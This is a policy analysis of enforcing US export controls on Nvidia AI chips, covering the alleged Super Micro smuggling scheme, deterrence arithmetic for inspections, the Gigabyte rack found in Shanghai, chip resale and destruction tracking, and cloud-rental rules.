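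The court moved Liaw's jury trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a federal grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. The Securities and Exchange Commission has also demanded documents. In August, Taiwan indicted nine people who allegedly helped forge papers for illegal server exports to China. They include a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

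Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identifies Company-1, relying on unnamed sources, as OBON, a Bangkok company central to Thailand's national AI effort. It also lists Alibaba among several end customers. Quartz (2026) notes that US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba says it has no business relationship with OBON or Super Micro and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

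Super Micro has investigated itself twice. Supermicro (2026) announced in August that its independent directors had found no evidence that any current senior manager knew of the scheme. They also had not found that the company "directly sold" controlled products to "known" restricted parties. That finding does not cover indirect sales, and in the alleged scheme the direct buyer was Company-1. The company dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its rules.

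The earlier inquiry, in 2024, examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, although the dates in the court records suggest that the scheme was already under way. If 5 per cent of a company's export transactions were corrupt, a random sample as small as 11 would have only a 43 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer would then still have to recognise that the paperwork was false.

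### Which control failed

Careful firms protect an inventory count by having independent people do it, giving little notice, and requiring proof that each item is genuine. If the allegations are true, all three safeguards were weak here, but some of these weaknesses mattered more than others.

The 2024 and August 2025 audits lacked independence. Super Micro was checking its 11th-largest customer of fiscal 2024, which brought in $99.7 million in revenue, and one of the accused sat on Super Micro's board. A sound rule would have barred anyone who earned money from the account from choosing the auditor, and required at least two people to attend and stay in the room. But the defendants allegedly prepared the same kind of display for a Commerce Department officer who visited in December. Independence is therefore not enough if the inspector only reads stickers.

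Short notice would have made the August staging harder. Sun allegedly planned it for about 100 people, with forklifts, meals and a shuttle bus to the hotel, which was too much to organise in an afternoon. By December the dummies already existed, so there was less to prepare. A surprise visit is unlikely to expose a holder who keeps dummies in place permanently.

The most serious failure was the lack of proof of identity. The replicas had the labels and appearance of real servers, so an inspector who relied on those could not tell them apart. A fairly simple remedy was to choose some servers at random, plug them in, and verify the identity of the chips inside by attestation, which fails on a non-working replica.

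Testing very few servers would have been enough to detect dummies. If all 2,107 units were dummies, one test would have exposed them. If half were, five random tests would have had a 97 per cent chance of including at least one dummy, and if a tenth were, 29 random tests would have had a 95 per cent chance. An inspector could bring a power supply and test equipment to the warehouse, or have the chosen servers taken under seal to a laboratory.

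Some servers won't start when an inspector tests them, because they are faulty or need cooling that the warehouse lacks. The inspector should treat these as unverified and have them tested elsewhere, rather than rely on their labels. If 20 out of 20 fail to start, the inspector has grounds for suspicion whatever the cause, because the customer has bought expensive machines it cannot use.

A desk check might have raised suspicion even earlier. If the 2,107 units were servers that each drew 10 kilowatts, running them would take about 21 megawatts, before cooling. The power company and the landlord could have told an auditor whether Company-1 had a site with that much power. Auditors should ask them directly, because the holder in this case allegedly supplied false leases. They should also ask any buyer that still has thousands of scarce, fast-ageing servers boxed in warehouses why it ordered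 them.

A 30-day deadline for attestation after delivery would also have flagged the shipments. Attestations for servers that arrived in mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by mid-June, giving Super Micro a reason to stop shipping two months before the August audit.

### When diversion pays

An inventory deters a holder only if the expected loss from being caught outweighs the profit. Diversion pays when

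G > p × r × L

G is the gain from diverting the chips, p is the probability of detection, and L is everything the diverter loses if punished, including fines, forfeited profit and future business. The factor r is the probability that detection leads to punishment. The formula includes it because a mismatch alone is not proof, and some of those responsible may be out of reach.

The Department of Justice gives the total value of the servers in the Super Micro case, but neither a price per server nor the price that Chinese buyers paid, so the figures in this example are assumptions. Suppose a reseller buys 100 eight-chip servers for $400,000 each, or $40 million in all, and sells them in China for $60 million, a premium of 50 per cent. Brokers, freight and false papers cost $2 million, leaving a gain of $18 million. If punishment would cost the reseller twice what it paid for the servers, L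 is $80 million, and the reseller breaks even when p × r, the probability of being detected and punished, is 18 ÷ 80, or 22.5 per cent. If only half of all detections led to punishment, inspectors would need a detection probability of 45 per cent to deter the reseller.

If the costs are small, the price of a server doesn't affect the break-even chance of punishment, because the gain and the loss are both proportional to the price. That chance is then the premium divided by the loss, each as a share of the purchase price.

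| Premium in China | Loss of half the purchase price | Loss equal to the purchase price | Loss of twice the purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 25% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 100% | no chance is high enough | 100% | 50% |

A reseller might earn a 50 per cent premium and stand to lose twice the purchase price if punished. At the 25 per cent detection rate that Epoch AI assumes, even punishing every detected case would only just deter that reseller. At 10 per cent, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the reseller would still expect a substantial profit.

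Individual prosecutions are a poor guide to p because smugglers who are never caught do not appear in indictments. In another case, the Department of Justice alleges that a group used Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never handled any real estate, to buy chips for China. Law enforcement stopped two of the four alleged shipments, but the detection rate across all smuggling could be lower than one half.

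The loss depends heavily on who is punished. Liaw, who is 71, faces up to 20 years in prison on the most serious count, and few people his age would risk that for a sales target if they thought conviction was likely. A shell company with no assets loses almost nothing when it closes. Chang, whom prosecutors still called a fugitive in March, has so far avoided trial. BIS can raise L for shell companies by requiring a deposit before delivery that is returned as their chips pass later checks. It can also make the seller responsible for choosing customers that are easy to find again.

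Super Micro's own history suggests that penalties can be small. In 2006 it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. It paid three government departments a total of $454,727, and the sentencing memo called the fines "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes", according to Gerut. Those were small shipments under older rules, so a court would be unlikely to set the same amount today, but $454,727 is less than 0.1 per cent of $510 million.

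Nvidia told Fortune (2026) that smuggling is "a losing proposition across the board", including for buyers, because the company gives diverted systems no service or support. The lack of support should lower what a Chinese buyer will pay, since a failed chip is harder to replace, but evidently not by enough to stop the smuggling. If the allegations are right, buyers took half a billion dollars' worth of servers in a few weeks with no prospect of support.

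The premium also responds to enforcement. When inspectors catch more smugglers, fewer chips reach China and buyers bid more for the rest, which raises the gain for the remaining smugglers. Legal sales of a similar chip push the premium down. BIS should therefore track grey-market prices for each model and check more often when a premium rises, even though the rise may mean that the existing checks are working.

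### The price of fooling the count

The same arithmetic shows how much a holder would pay to defeat an inspection. In the example with 100 servers, suppose a site visit has a 95 per cent chance of finding the gap and half of all detections lead to punishment. The expected loss is 0.95 × 0.5 × $80 million, or $38 million, so diversion for a gain of $18 million looks unprofitable. If the holder can reduce the chance of detection to nearly zero by spending $1 million on replicas, diversion becomes profitable again, with a net gain of about $17 million.

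Bribing an inspector may be cheaper still. A holder who stands to gain $18 million could offer an inspector several years' salary, and the inspector would only have to step away during the inspection. BIS can make bribery harder by assigning inspectors at the last minute and sending them in pairs from different employers. Attestation also helps, because BIS can verify the signed replies at its own office instead of taking the inspector's word that the chips are genuine. But BIS still depends on the inspector to make sure the replies come from the machines in the room.

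Defenders of imperfect checks can reasonably reply that a rich holder who can defeat a count still has to spend money, involve more people and tell more lies, all of which leaves evidence. The Super Micro case supports only part of this argument.

The cost was probably trivial. If all 2,107 units were replicas costing $2,000 each, and the staging cost another $1 million, the total would be about $5.2 million, or 0.2 per cent of what Company-1 spent on servers. Even a premium of 5 per cent would have covered that total many times over.

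The evidence was far more valuable. Prosecutors have surveillance footage of the labels being moved, messages about the audit, and an alleged false identity given to a federal officer. If there had been no inspection to prepare for, prosecutors would have had only a paper trail that Company-1 could have tried to explain as an ordinary resale. Sun also pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct justice, which was not one of the three charges announced in March. Everyone involved in an operation that needs about 100 people is also a potential witness.

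That evidence did not stop the shipments. The $510 million worth of servers had gone by mid-May, before the footage was recorded around December. The Department of Justice has not said what first alerted investigators, so it is unclear whether any of the three checks did. It is also unclear how far the December display succeeded. The department calls it an attempt to pass the inspection, while the chief executive of Supermicro (2026) wrote in a letter that the schemes deceived both federal authorities and the company's compliance team.

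An easily faked count can also do harm, because a clean result can lead a seller to lift a hold on shipments. Super Micro's compliance staff had put shipments on hold, but the orders continued after the August audit. Without the audit, the staff would at least have kept their doubts. A label count can be grounds for opening an investigation, but a seller should never close one because of it. The seller should lift a hold only after a random sample of the customer's chips has passed attestation.

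### When a chip can leave the record

Chips lose value as faster ones appear, so the profit from diverting them shrinks over time. Suppose a $400,000 server loses half its value every two years. After one year it is worth about $283,000, and a Chinese buyer paying a 50 per cent premium would pay $424,000. A shell company that bought the server to resell would make only 6 per cent after waiting a year, before paying brokers and freight. Checks in the first year are more useful than later ones because they force such a company either to sell at once and be caught or to hold the goods until most of the profit has gone.

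An established data centre loses less by waiting, because it can rent the chips out in the meantime. After a year, it could still earn about $141,000 more by selling a server in China than by selling it legally, down from $200,000 at the start. BIS would therefore have to keep checking such holders for longer.

Chips could be deleted from the registry once checking them costs more than the protection is worth, but the Janford Realtor case illustrates the risk of deleting them too soon. Two completed shipments in that case allegedly took 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025, more than four years after Nvidia launched that model. A registry that dropped chips after four years would have stopped tracking A100s while smugglers were still buying them.

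A price limit could miss old chips, which are cheap individually but useful in bulk. A buyer who can't get new chips may buy three times as many old ones instead. An A100 has roughly a third of an H100's computing power, so 30,000 A100s would have about as much as 10,000 H100s.

Reducing the checks gradually and keeping the entry would be better. BIS could rank chips roughly as the electronics maker in the GAO study ranked its stock, but by computing power and current price in China. New models might report every week, while models that smugglers no longer want might need only a yearly list from the operator and an occasional return request. If the premium for an old model rose again, BIS could restore the frequent checks, because it would still know which chips to look for and where they had last been.

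A chip could leave the active record when exporters no longer need a licence to send that model anywhere, or when someone independent of the holder has confirmed its destruction. The registry should still archive the entry instead of deleting it, because American chip controls have changed several times since 2022 and a model that needs no licence one year may need one the next. Cases of missing chips should also stay open, since a later rule change doesn't make an earlier diversion legal.

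Operators would welcome less frequent checks on old chips, and some would try to abuse this by declaring new chips as old ones. The registry should therefore have each chip attest its model one last time before moving it to the less frequent schedule.

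## Resale, repair and scrapping

A shop's perpetual inventory stops tracking an item when it is sold. Chip diversion usually happens after the sale, because an easy way to get chips is to have somebody buy them lawfully and pass them on. A manufacturer can therefore record every chip correctly as in stock or sold and still learn nothing about diversion from those records.

In November 2026, journalists followed one machine's serial number back from Shanghai to its first sale.

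### The Gigabyte rack

On 27 November, Bloomberg reported that a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. Shipping Blackwell chips to China has always required a US licence. According to the story, which The Business Times carried as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), the rack was a GB300 NVL72, a model that holds 72 Blackwell chips, stands two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kg. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that such machines were too big to smuggle.

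Reporters found the rack in loan documents submitted to Chinese regulators in November, which included its serial number. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank. Even at $60,000 each, its 72 chips would be worth only about $4.3 million, so the bank presumably took other security too. According to Stan (2026), *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, Bloomberg looked up the serial number in a public warranty database, which listed the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte as the maker. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought the rack.

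*Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that Gigabyte said on 30 November it had matched the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte did not name the customer and did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. *自家AI伺服器遭爆流入中國、盤中挫逾半根停板！ 技嘉急澄清：合法出口馬來西亞* (黃, 2026) reports that Gigabyte described the rack as a sample unit shipped with an export permit. The company was comparing its records with customs papers and had asked the customer for proof of where the rack went.

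DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026) reports that the permission came from the United States and that Gigabyte said it was also a victim. If BIS issued the permit, it has had the customer's name on file for about a year.

Gigabyte had relied on written assurances. It requires customers to promise not to divert its servers and tells them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) points out that a seller cannot tell from a signed pledge where a rack ends up. A pledge does make it harder for a buyer to plead ignorance later, and the seller can sue or stop supplying a buyer who breaks it, but only after finding out about the breach. Gigabyte could have asked the customer to have the rack's 72 chips attest once a month, which would be little work for a single machine.

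### What the serial number showed

The serial number identified the builder, whose sales records gave the first buyer, the country and the approximate date. That is more than investigators usually get from a smuggled machine, but it covers only the beginning of the rack's history. Stan notes that such equipment often passes through several hands and that smugglers often send it first to a country without restrictions. The serial number alone can't establish whether the Malaysian customer sent the rack to China itself, sold it in good faith to a local firm, or lost it to a thief.

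The rack may not be in Shanghai. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), an AFP story, reports that Gigabyte was still investigating whether the rack there was the one it had shipped. A borrower could copy the serial number of someone else's rack to get a bigger loan. Banks usually inspect expensive collateral, so it is more likely that the rack in Shanghai is the one Gigabyte shipped, but an attestation would settle the matter. It would also show whether the original 72 chips are still inside, which can't be determined from the rack's serial number.

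The discovery took a good deal of luck. The borrower pledged the rack instead of just using it. The papers included a serial number and were open to reporters, who had a reason to read them because the data centre's connections were already in the news. The warranty database was public, and Gigabyte was willing to check its sales. If any of these had been missing, the investigation would have ended sooner or never started.

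Without a traceable number, a reader can learn little about other equipment in Chinese financial records. The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) describes dozens of filings that Reuters examined in a central-bank registry of equipment used to secure financing. They list up to 764 servers and computing modules, worth $270 million, but don't establish whether the servers contained banned chips or how and when the equipment entered China.

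One filing lists 128 servers with eight chips each and a combined speed of 989 petaflops, or about 966 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is equally close to Nvidia's published figures for the H100, which needed a licence, and the H800, a version that exporters could sell to China legally until late 2023. With the serial numbers, Nvidia could have identified the model and when the chips left the factory.

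The date of a transfer matters as much as the model of the chip. In April 2024, Reuters found that Chinese organisations had obtained restricted chips through local resellers, in servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro, but it could not establish whether the resellers had bought them before the controls tightened. A record of each transfer would have shown when the resellers bought them.

With a registry, BIS could make such discoveries less dependent on luck by regularly comparing the serial numbers of missing chips with loan filings, auction lists, warranty claims and second-hand advertisements. This would cost little, but after the publicity in November, Chinese borrowers have good reason to leave serial numbers out of their paperwork. Regular checks in Malaysia would be more dependable. If the rack had reported its location every week, it would have missed a report soon after somebody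 unplugged it, and BIS could have asked the customer about it months before the loan.

### What can happen to a chip after its first sale

A chip may run for five years or more, and in that time its owner, its holder and the board it sits on can all change. Its record has to stay accurate through all of these changes, not just resale.

| Event | Who should report it | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
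| Resale | seller and buyer | the seller already has the money, and the buyer may want to stay hidden |
| Leasing | leasing company and operator | each may assume the other has done it |
| Use as loan security | borrower and lender | the chip hasn't moved, and the borrower may want to keep its debts private |
| Insolvency | the administrator who takes over the firm's assets | the staff who knew the export conditions may have left |
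| Repair return | sender and repair centre | a clerk may log the type of part without its serial number |
| Sale of parts | whoever takes the server apart | a scrap dealer may not know which parts are controlled |
| Scrapping | holder and recycler | forgetting costs the holder nothing, and a false report can hide a sale |

Each further resale also makes it less likely that the chip's owner agreed to the conditions of the first one. Gigabyte's customer signed an assurance, but a firm that bought the rack from that customer would have signed nothing with Gigabyte and might not know about the conditions.

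When servers are leased, one firm owns them and another holds them. In one of the 2024 deals that Reuters found, an arm of AVIC, a state-backed Chinese aviation and defence group, financed 128 servers worth $57 million and leased them to a cloud company. The lessor could decide what happened to the servers after the lease ended. At that point a lessor may have hundreds of used servers to sell and no data centre to put them in, so the registry should send reminders to both firms before the lease runs out.

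A pledge of chips as collateral is worth recording, even though it changes neither the owner nor the holder, because the lender can take the chips and sell them if the borrower stops paying. The lender may be a bank that has never dealt with export controls, and an entry that names it lets BIS explain the rules before the sale.

Lenders could also help the registry track chips. A bank that lends against a rack of chips wants to confirm that the rack exists, and it wants the serial numbers so that the borrower can't pledge the same rack to another bank. The registry could let banks check both, in return for a report whenever they seize or sell chips. A bank in Singapore might well accept, but a bank in Shanghai would be unlikely to help an American agency find chips that the bank's customers had smuggled.

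Insolvency is probably the most dangerous of these events for a record, because a large stock can change hands quickly through someone who wasn't involved in the original purchase. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company fails with 2,000 chips that would sell locally for $60 million, and a broker for a Chinese buyer offers 50 per cent more. The administrator has to get as much as possible for the creditors, who would gain $30 million from the higher bid. He may not know that the sale needs an American licence. BIS should contact him as soon as the failure becomes public and give him the list of serial numbers, so that he can't later say he didn't know. It could also ask the manufacturer to find lawful buyers, since a quick legal sale would make the broker's offer less tempting.

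Repairs involve two chip movements that are easy to confuse. A data centre returns a failed chip, and the repair centre immediately sends a different one from stock. Weeks later, the repair centre fixes the failed chip and ships it to another customer, perhaps in another country. If the clerk logs only "one chip in, one chip out", the quantities balance, but the record lists both chips at the wrong sites.

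A dishonest operator could exploit warranty returns by putting a working chip's label on a dead chip and sending back the dead one. The registry would record that the working chip had left the building, and the operator could sell it. The repair centre should therefore check the processor as well as the label, by reading its electronic identifier or, if the processor won't start, the factory markings on its package.

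Someone who removes a processor from its board has a valuable part without the serial number that customers normally see, and an empty board that still has a valid number. The registry should mark the board as empty and keep the entry for the processor open under its device identifier. A buyer can check that identifier only after mounting the processor on another board and switching it on, so a dealer in loose processors could hold diverted stock for a long time without anyone noticing.

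### Who is liable after a resale

Whether a seller is responsible for a later diversion depends mainly on what it knew. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under BIS's guidance, an exporter must inquire about warning signs in a transaction and may not "self-blind" by avoiding information. Warning signs include a customer ordering far more chips than its business needs or refusing to say where it will install them.

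Gigabyte says it had a permit and a written assurance, and did not know of a resale. If that is accurate, it would be hard to make a case against it for the late-2025 shipment. Its position is different now that the customer's rack has reportedly turned up in Shanghai. Gigabyte believes it made further small shipments to the same customer after the one in late 2025, and says it will stop supplying the customer if it finds a breach. It should stop before then, because the report is about as clear a warning sign as a seller could get, and the customer can dispel the suspicion by showing the rack to an inspector. According to 黃, Gigabyte will wait for American approval before making shipments covered by the new November rule, which should give BIS a chance to ask about the rack first.

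The knowledge standard can discourage sellers from tracking their chips after a sale, because a seller that discovers a suspicious gap must act or risk punishment. The rule against self-blinding covers firms that deliberately avoid information, but it is harder to apply to a firm that simply has no system for collecting any. BIS could correct this incentive by requiring a minimum number of checks after each large sale and treating sellers leniently if they promptly report what they find.

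Foreign resellers are liable too. Avellar and Grunewald quote a US government summary of the principle, "the law follows the goods". A Malaysian firm that sends chips under US export controls to China without a licence breaks American law even if no American takes part. BIS can act alone to impose a civil penalty on the firm, but in a criminal case the Justice Department has to indict the people responsible and get another country to arrest and extradite them.

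These powers work best against a reseller that needs a supply of new chips and keeps money in banks that deal with the United States. They are much weaker against a shell company whose owners stay in a country that won't extradite them. BIS may also struggle to prove which firm broke the law. If the Shanghai rack passed through four companies and two have closed, each surviving company can say it sold the rack to a respectable buyer. A record in which both sides confirmed each transfer would at least identify the last firm that could show a lawful delivery.

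### Remedies and their cost to honest traders

Most second-hand sales are legal and useful. They let universities and small companies buy computing power they couldn't otherwise afford, and let data centres recover some of their costs. A measure that stopped a few smugglers by making every used chip unsaleable would do more harm than good, and might push honest sellers towards buyers who ask no questions.

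The mildest remedy is to require sellers to report each sale to the registry and buyers to accept the same duty if they resell the chip. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that firms with a strong record of compliance could earn exemptions from licensing if they report every resale or relocation. Established dealers would then avoid the delay of applying for a license.

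A dealer who sells 60 batches of used chips a year and takes 20 minutes to report each sale would spend 20 hours a year on reporting, which is trivial for goods of this value. The reporting duty fails as soon as one buyer lies, but by then the registry has the name of the firm that sold to that buyer. Honest sellers also have an incentive to report, because they remain the recorded holder until they do. On balance, this duty is the best of the remedies, and the others are more useful as support for it than as substitutes.

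Manufacturers could go further and require their consent before any resale. They could then screen a buyer before the chip moves, and they know the market better than BIS does. But they also sell new chips, which compete with used ones, so a manufacturer that wanted to keep prices up could reject harmless sales or take months to answer. It would also learn who was buying from its competitors' customers and at what scale.

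American law limits how far a manufacturer can control resale by itself. In Impression Products v. Lexmark (2017), the Supreme Court held that a company can't use its patents to restrict what happens to a product after selling it, even if the sale took place abroad. The company can write a resale condition into its contract, but it can normally enforce the condition only against the customer who signed. A consent requirement that bound every later buyer would therefore need a legal rule. If BIS made such a rule, it should let manufacturers object only on export-control grounds and let the sale proceed if the manufacturer hasn't answered within, say, five working days.

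Withdrawing warranty and software support is easier because the manufacturer already controls both. It could refuse repairs and software updates for any chip that the registry lists as missing. Nvidia already says it doesn't support diverted systems, but people evidently still buy them. Independent repairers can fix some faults, and chips can keep running on year-old software.

The threat of losing a warranty may influence honest traders more than smugglers. If a warranty passed to the second owner only when both sides registered the sale, buyers would have a reason to insist on registration. If buyers would pay 5 per cent more for a $200,000 used server with a valid warranty, the seller would gain $10,000 by registering the sale. That won't sway anyone who can get an extra $100,000 in China, but it would lead to the registration of many lawful sales that otherwise leave chips listed as missing.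 If every resale cancelled the warranty, second owners would no longer contact the manufacturer, and the people running the registry would lose track of their chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a much stronger form of withdrawal, in which a chip disables itself unless it receives regular authorisation. They compare this with an iPhone that its owner can deactivate after a theft. If the lock could not be bypassed, a smuggled chip would lose most of its value, so this would deter diversion better than any warranty rule.

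The harms would be much larger too. In the earlier example of a million chips with an ordinary error rate of 0.5 per cent, an automatic shut-off for every mismatch would disable 2,000 diverted chips and 4,990 lawful ones. A fault in the authorisation service could disable many more at once. Foreign governments would also object more strongly to an American off-switch in their data centres than to a list of serial numbers. If governments ever adopt such a lock, a person should review each case before the lock disables a chip, and the holder should have time to produce the chip.

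A public lookup service that told buyers only whether the registry lists a given serial number as missing would do less harm. It would protect honest buyers and lower the price of diverted chips outside China. Smugglers could also use it to find numbers that aren't listed as missing and print them on labels, so buyers of expensive machines should ask for an attestation before they pay.

### Verified destruction

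Scrapping needs its own safeguard because it is the only ordinary event that ends the search for a chip. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that every chip declared inoperable or obsolete go through verified decommissioning, much like the disposal of chemical or nuclear materials, so that nobody can quietly resell it. For chips, the procedure could work like this:

1. The holder tells the registry which chip it wants to scrap. The status changes to "awaiting destruction" and the case stays open.
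2. If the chip still runs, it attests one last time.
3. The holder sends it under seal to the manufacturer or an approved recycler, which confirms receipt.
4. The recycler compares the board's label with the markings on the processor, photographs both, and shreds the processor in front of a witness who works for neither firm.
5. The registry closes the case but keeps the chip's device identifier on a watch list.

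Chips that no longer run are the weak point, because they are identified by their labels and markings. Someone could move a working chip's label to a dead board, have that board shredded and sell the working chip. The manufacturer can make this harder by examining a random sample of dead chips with factory equipment before they are shredded. The watch list can expose the fraud later, because a chip that attests after its reported destruction proves that the report was false, but only if the new owner connects the chip to a checking service.

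Having witnesses watch chips being destroyed would not cost much. If a million chips a year reached the end of their lives and one witness could oversee the destruction of 500 a day, the work would take 2,000 days, or about nine people working 220 days each. Collecting chips from small sites would probably cost more than the witnesses.

Compulsory destruction at a fixed age would be far more expensive. If a million old chips were still worth $5,000 each, destroying them would waste $5 billion of equipment, most of it lawfully owned. The rule should cover only how chips are scrapped and let owners decide when. Recyclers could still recover the metals, and owners could still sell uncontrolled parts such as fans and power supplies.

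### Titles for vehicles

Cars have a record that stays with them through resale. American states issue a title for each car, which lists its identification number, its owner and usually any lender with a claim on it. The seller signs the title over, and the buyer needs it to register the car. Junkyards report the cars they receive to a national database, and customs officers ask for proof of ownership before a used car leaves the country. The system covers most of the events that a chip record would have to cover, including loans and scrapping, yet the second-hand trade is still large.

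Thieves get around the car title system by copying a legitimate car's identification number onto a stolen one, much as smugglers move labels between servers. A chip's device key would be harder to copy, so a title for chips could be more secure in this respect than one for cars.

But buyers ask for a car's title because they need number plates, and the police can stop a car without them. A data centre can run a chip indoors for years without anyone checking its title. Lenders, insurers and cloud customers could do some of the enforcement by refusing to deal with chips that have no title. This might work in Singapore or Malaysia, where operators depend on foreign banks and customers, but Shanghai Innovation Bank would have had no reason to ask for an American title before it accepted the rack.

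## Cloud access: chips that stay in place while their use crosses borders

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can use them over the internet without moving them, whereas the Gigabyte rack had to cross a border before anyone in Shanghai could use it.

Some customers may not need the internet to use chips abroad. Fortune (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with data on hard drives. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports. If the reports are right, only people and hard drives crossed the border, and a chip inventory would not record either of them.

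### Counting operations as well as chips

Someone who rents chips is buying computation, meaning the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform:

computation = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Peak speed is the most operations one chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed a real program achieves, which is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second (about that of an H100), and uses them at 40 per cent utilisation for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

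10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 10,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about a tenth of the 10²⁶-operation training run in the earlier sampling example. Whoever the customer was, the stock record shows 10,000 chips at the start and end of the month, with no receipts, issues or mismatches.

A good inventory is still necessary, because the number of chips is one of the four factors. The manufacturer publishes the peak speed, and the data centre's logs give the time. Utilisation is the hardest to establish because it depends on the customer's program. An auditor who doesn't know it can set it to 1 and get an upper limit, here 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

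### What US law says about renting

For years, US export controls did not cover cloud computing. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and repeated it in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company even if exporting the same chips to China would have required a licence.

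But exporters still needed a licence for chips destined for a company headquartered in China. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) notes that this requirement predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so it stayed in force when BIS stopped enforcing that rule. A cloud company could buy chips for its own business and rent them to a Chinese customer, but it needed a licence to buy them on the customer's behalf. These two cases are hard to tell apart when one customer rents all of the company's chips.

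BIS licences for chips that may go to China also require the company receiving the chips to screen its customers rigorously, to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

The November 2026 rule goes much further. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP per chip. The threshold is therefore about 760 such chips, or 95 eight-chip servers. For the newer B200, which has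 a TPP of about 36,000, the threshold is about 330 chips.

The threshold limits how fast a customer can compute but not its total computation. A customer running 760 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would perform about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, nearly as many as the 10,000 chips in the example performed in a month.

If a data centre crosses the threshold only after it has received its chips, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence. Centres that were above the threshold before the rule have 90 days to get one or, in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security, "face future export restrictions". AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. The threat should work on operators that need new chips every year, but it is weaker against a company that already has all the chips it wants.

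| Arrangement since 19 November 2026 | Licence under these rules? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company has chips bought for it and installed in Malaysia | yes, whatever the quantity |
| A Malaysian data centre starts renting 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company | yes |
| An American company's data centre in Malaysia does the same | yes; the American exemption covers only the licence for shipments to the five higher-risk countries |
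| A data centre rents 400 H100s to its only Chinese customer and has no linked sites | no, because it is below the threshold |
| A Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H100s to recommend products | no, because commercial recommender systems are exempt |

Other controls, such as those on military users, can still forbid a rental that this table allows. Operators with several Chinese customers also need to check how to aggregate them, because the rule refers in some places to "companies" and in others to "an entity". The law firm Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of aggregation among the main issues for public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. It also calls some of BIS's assertions about past rentals contestable, so the legality of older contracts is not entirely settled.

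Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position but does not wholly overturn it, because the rule controls the supply and use of chips, not cloud services as such. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 and sent to the Senate, would give BIS explicit power over remote access. A statute would last longer than the rule, because BIS can amend or withdraw the rule without a vote in Congress.

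ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, illustrates how much now depends on what a customer does with the chips. According to press reports, it planned to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. Those chips total about 1.3 billion TPP, more than 100 times the threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation and 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they would complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in about 36 days.

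Renting on this scale could be lawful before the November rule, so the reported plan is not evidence of a violation. Although the serial numbers and racks would be the same either way, using the chips to train a chatbot for ByteDance now requires a licence, while using them only to choose which videos to show TikTok users should fall under the exemption for recommender systems.

### The Megaspeed case

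Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported more chips than Nvidia catalogued at the company's sites. Some of the chips may have left those sites, and Chinese customers may have used others that stayed.

The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023. Its new Malaysian subsidiary quickly bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia products. Most came from the American branch of a Chinese company that the United States had already sanctioned for supplying technology to China's military. The 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported by November 2025 were worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records cited in Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*.

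More than half of those chips were Blackwells, and most of the Blackwells had arrived over six months earlier. When Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centres, they saw only a few thousand.

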